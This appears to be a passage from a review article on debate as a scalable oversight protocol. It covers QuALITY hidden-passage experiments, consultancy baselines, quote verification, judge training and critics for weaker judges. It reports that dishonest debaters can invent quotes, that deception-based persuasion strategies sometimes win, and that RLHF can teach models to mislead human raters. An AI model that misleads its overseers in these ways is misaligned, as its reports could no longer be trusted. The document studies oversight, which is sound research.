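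Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY, and described a case in which it clearly would. Suppose the judge understands only Spanish, few of the stories are in Spanish, and the expert doesn't know about the judge's limitation. In a debate, the judge has to guess whenever the quotes are in another language. An open consultant gains by choosing to argue for the correct answer every time, in case the judge can read the story.

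A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments replied that the 50% rule made the comparison fair. If an expert is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, so the score doesn't measure how well the judge supervises. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with an open form of debate, in which the debater also chooses its answer. Khan raised a different objection, that a non-expert might find arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational equally plausible. A lone expert could then choose either answer, whereas a debate would make the judge compare the two arguments.

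The dispute is partly about the purpose of the consultancy baseline. Ordinary consultancy can show what an opponent adds when the expert is unreliable, but researchers would have to compare debate with stronger alternatives to show that it is the best way to use an expert. Some later work has moved in that direction. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that researchers should compare debate and consultancy by how strongly each rewards telling the truth, not by judge accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a form of consultancy that never forces the expert to defend a falsehood.

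### Reruns with later models

Later experiments on the hidden-passage task have given conflicting results on whether stronger debaters help. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and improved the models' instructions instead of training the models. They began with 35 debating strategies, including appeals to reason, authority and emotion. Over 20 generations, they dropped the weaker half of each group of strategies after each tournament and had a model write variations on the rest.

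Strategies with higher Elo ratings also led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure comes from the smallest model and only ten questions. It also includes a group of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which probably made the relationship look stronger. In one run, strategies based on deception became more persuasive than those based on reason in the last two generations.

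In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, from a small Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in three-round debates. Models with higher general ability were better judges, but debaters' ability made little difference to how often the judge was right. This fits Radhakrishnan's result better than Khan's, though the test used only 20 QuALITY questions.

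Neither rerun used models close to the best of late 2026. Carro and colleagues used a more recent debater, Claude Opus 4.5, but did not hide a text from the judge. It therefore remains unclear whether newer models would use replies better on the hidden-passage task than the 2024 debaters did.

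## What controls and other tasks reveal about the testbed

Judges in these experiments would reach some of their accuracy without any debate, and some of it depends on features of the setup that a real supervisor may not have. Researchers have studied this by removing one part of the setup at a time and by trying debate on tasks with no hidden text.

### Answering without the debate

The wording of a question and its answers can give the answer away. Radhakrishnan's blind judge was right about 67% of the time without reading the arguments. Reading them raised accuracy to 77.7%, a gain of only about 11 points. In the study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% as a blind judge and 76% with debate, a gain of 28 points. Accuracy with debate was almost the same in both studies, but debate added far more in the second.

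The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Radhakrishnan used a random sample of questions, whereas Khan and colleagues kept only those that fewer than half of the timed annotators had answered correctly. Those annotators saw the answer options but barely had time to skim the story, so if the wording gave the answer away, most would have got it right and the filter would have removed the question. Training may explain the rest. Radhakrishnan's blind judge had learned from the correct answers to other questions, so it could pick up the question writers' habits, whereas GPT-4-Turbo had no such training.

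Human blind judges scored 60%, which is better than guessing. Khan and colleagues ran this test after the main experiment and used 24 new questions, because the judges had already seen the 47 main ones. A difference in difficulty between the two sets could therefore explain part of the gap between 60% and the 88% that people reached with debate. It is unlikely to explain much of it, because in each of several experiments with GPT-4 models as debaters, all with new questions, people who read finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time.

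A model might also remember the story, since Project Gutenberg publishes these texts online and language models have very likely trained on them. In the blind test, GPT-4-Turbo saw only the question and two answers and scored 48%, so it showed no sign of recalling the plots. A quote might help a model recall more, but the judge also saw quotes in consultancy and scored only 54%. Memory therefore probably added little to the judge's accuracy, although the judge's habit of agreeing with consultants could have hidden some of the effect. Newer models would need their own blind tests.

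### How much the quotes do

Khan and colleagues ran the quotes-only test that Michael and colleagues' study lacked, using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. This order was the same in debate and consultancy, and it matches the first study by Parrish and colleagues, in which snippets helped people and arguments did not.

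If nobody checked quotes, the debater defending the wrong answer about Si Pond could have invented a banquet scene of Si blushing and trying to return the gold watch. The honest debater could deny that the scene exists, but a judge without the story would have no reason to believe one side over the other.

The judges seem to have understood this. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' trials, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. More persuasive debaters also used longer verified quotes and made quotes up less often.

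Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concluded in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that on QuALITY, quote checking contributes more to judge accuracy than argument does. They doubted that people supervising a much more capable AI would have such a tool. Khan and colleagues expected other fields to have their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. That seems right for some questions, but checking an experiment takes far more work than checking that a quote appears in a text.

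The quotes-only result suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the search for evidence. An opponent can still be useful, because each debater has a reason to find the passage that the other leaves out. But arguments about what the evidence means helped the dishonest side more than the honest side, at least with this judge.

### A reward model that couldn't check the answer

In one training experiment on QuALITY, the judge had neither the story nor verified quotes. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026) re-examined a 2025 study that trained models to answer QuALITY questions and argue for their answers. The original researchers reported that RLHF made the models more convincing to people but no more accurate.

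The critics found two problems in the code. A reward model, which stands in for human raters during training, scored each answer after seeing the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. The critics asked GPT-4o whether each shortened text contained enough information to answer the question, and it answered no for 86% to 88% of them. With no way to learn which answer was right, their retrained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

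The original study's first author told the critics that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had not seen the story either. The original authors also considered limited information a realistic part of human evaluation. But Khan's judges were given verified quotes and, in debates, an opponent's case. The reward model was given only one argument, with no way to check whether any of it was true.

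The critics then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had ended near 50%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story made most of the difference. They tested only one of the study's two reward models for QuALITY and did not repeat the experiments with people. They accept that RLHF can reward misleading answers, but object that this experiment made honesty almost impossible to learn.

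### Questions that suit a debate

Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY partly because a long story offers quotes for either side. Their filters relied on annotators who had agreed on the answer. Someone supervising an AI on a new problem can't select questions this way, because nobody yet knows the answer.

The setup also favours questions that a few quotes can settle. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly. In 26% of them, quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer, and in 14%, the correct answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. Such questions may be more common outside QuALITY, whose writers had to produce questions with clear answers.

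Some official answers are doubtful even after filtering, so Michael and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at about 92.5%, even for a perfect judge. A perfect judge picks the answer that the story supports better, which counts as a mistake when the official answer is the other one. At that ceiling, a perfect judge would make about 12 such mistakes in the 154 human debates. The actual judges made 24 mistakes, so doubtful labels could account for up to half of them.

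Models that can read the whole story also fall short of 100%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% in Khan and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o scored 95% and 92% on two sets of questions in the ICLR Blogposts critique. The shortfall reflects both bad labels and misreadings by the models. Khan's stricter filter seems to have removed most of the bad labels from the 47 questions that people judged. When several people's votes were combined, debate reached up to 98% accuracy on those questions, which leaves room for about one wrong label.

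### Early trials with nothing hidden

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on tasks with no information gap, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

In one set of trials, GPT-4 was both debater and judge on ten benchmarks. The judge did worse after a debate than GPT-4 did by answering directly, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In another set, GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, but the debates did not improve Claude 2's answers on tasks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The team suspected that Claude 2 could not evaluate the arguments well enough. A judge that can see the whole problem can ignore the debate and rely on its own answer, which a judge of a hidden story cannot do.

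One reader objected online that the study's abstract made the results sound too general, because hidden-passage debate is a narrow domain that assumes judges and debaters are equally clever and differ only in what they know. One of the study's authors agreed that debate needed testing elsewhere, but did not consider the failed trials strong evidence against it, since the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had trained no models. The author suggested a better test that would keep GPT-4 as the judge and use future, stronger models as debaters. If debate still didn't help GPT-4 on tasks where the newer models were far ahead, the author would think less of debate.

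### Nine tasks compared

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and consultant. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. They compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone.

| Type of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
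|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (three tasks, including QuALITY) | More accurate | More accurate, except with Gemma 7B |
| No hidden text (five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge) | More accurate | GPT-3.5 gained (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B did worse |
| Questions with images (one task, Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge) | More accurate | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

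Debate also beats consultancy on tasks without hidden text, but on those tasks it mostly doesn't beat the judge answering alone. The most useful evidence about a skill gap comes from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. One gained a little from debate, and the other showed no clear gain. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

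Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and 11 of the mistakes were errors in the judge's own logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that point. When human judges couldn't see the story, by contrast, the debates they judged wrongly usually lacked a decisive quote.

The same experiments are relevant to Fabien Roger's proposal to let the expert choose a side. The consultant chose the correct answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of those without hidden text and 71% of those with images. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with this open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. Roger had predicted that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY, and the result is consistent with this,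 though it combines QuALITY with two other tasks. But judges believed consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In open debate, judges caught far more of the expert's wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

### Training the judge

Language models get little practice at judging debates, and Kenton and colleagues thought training might help. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each judge trained on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. For comparison, a blind judge trained on the same questions without the debates. Both then answered 1,000 new questions.

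| Judge | No debate | Debate between copies of the judge's model | Debate between GPT-4o models, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.8% |

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judges both gained at least six points from GPT-4o's debates. For GPT-3.5, almost all of the gain depended on stronger debaters. GPT-4o mini gained nearly five points from debates between copies of itself, so a skill gap explains less of its improvement. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never beat the trained blind judge, whichever model debated. Training on debates between models of very different ability also failed, perhaps because the judge learned to ignore the arguments.

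### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a test with much newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In debate, a critic from the same model agrees or disagrees before the judge decides. Open consultancy has no critic. The judge can see the problem and the solution in both cases.

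The researchers measured judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because consultancy tends to make judges approve everything. For correct solutions and incorrect ones separately, they calculated:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For incorrect solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never rejects an incorrect one.

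| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

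With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

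Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. Still, the condition is useful because developers can test for it before relying on a critic. It is also consistent with the logic puzzle results in Kenton and colleagues' study, where debaters found the flaw but the judge didn't use it.

Replies again made little difference. When the researchers dropped every speech after the critic's first verdict, the judges in the three successful pairs reached the same decision 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. The weak effect of replies is therefore not limited to hidden stories, at least when the debaters have not been trained to debate.

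### People and models as judges

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which used debates about unfamiliar science and technology, suggests that people may benefit from debate where weaker models do not. The team recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about the topics. Even with debate, these judges were right only 57.6% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, compared with at least 95% for combined votes in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates. The topics and judges differed, so the gap does not directly measure what quotes contribute, but people clearly found the science and technology debates much harder to judge.

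Debate had mixed effects on model judges. When the researchers did not instruct the judges to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. They already answered at least 86% of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than judges do when the story is hidden from them. The small Gemma-3-4B had more room to improve, but its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma 7B had also done worse with debate in 2024.
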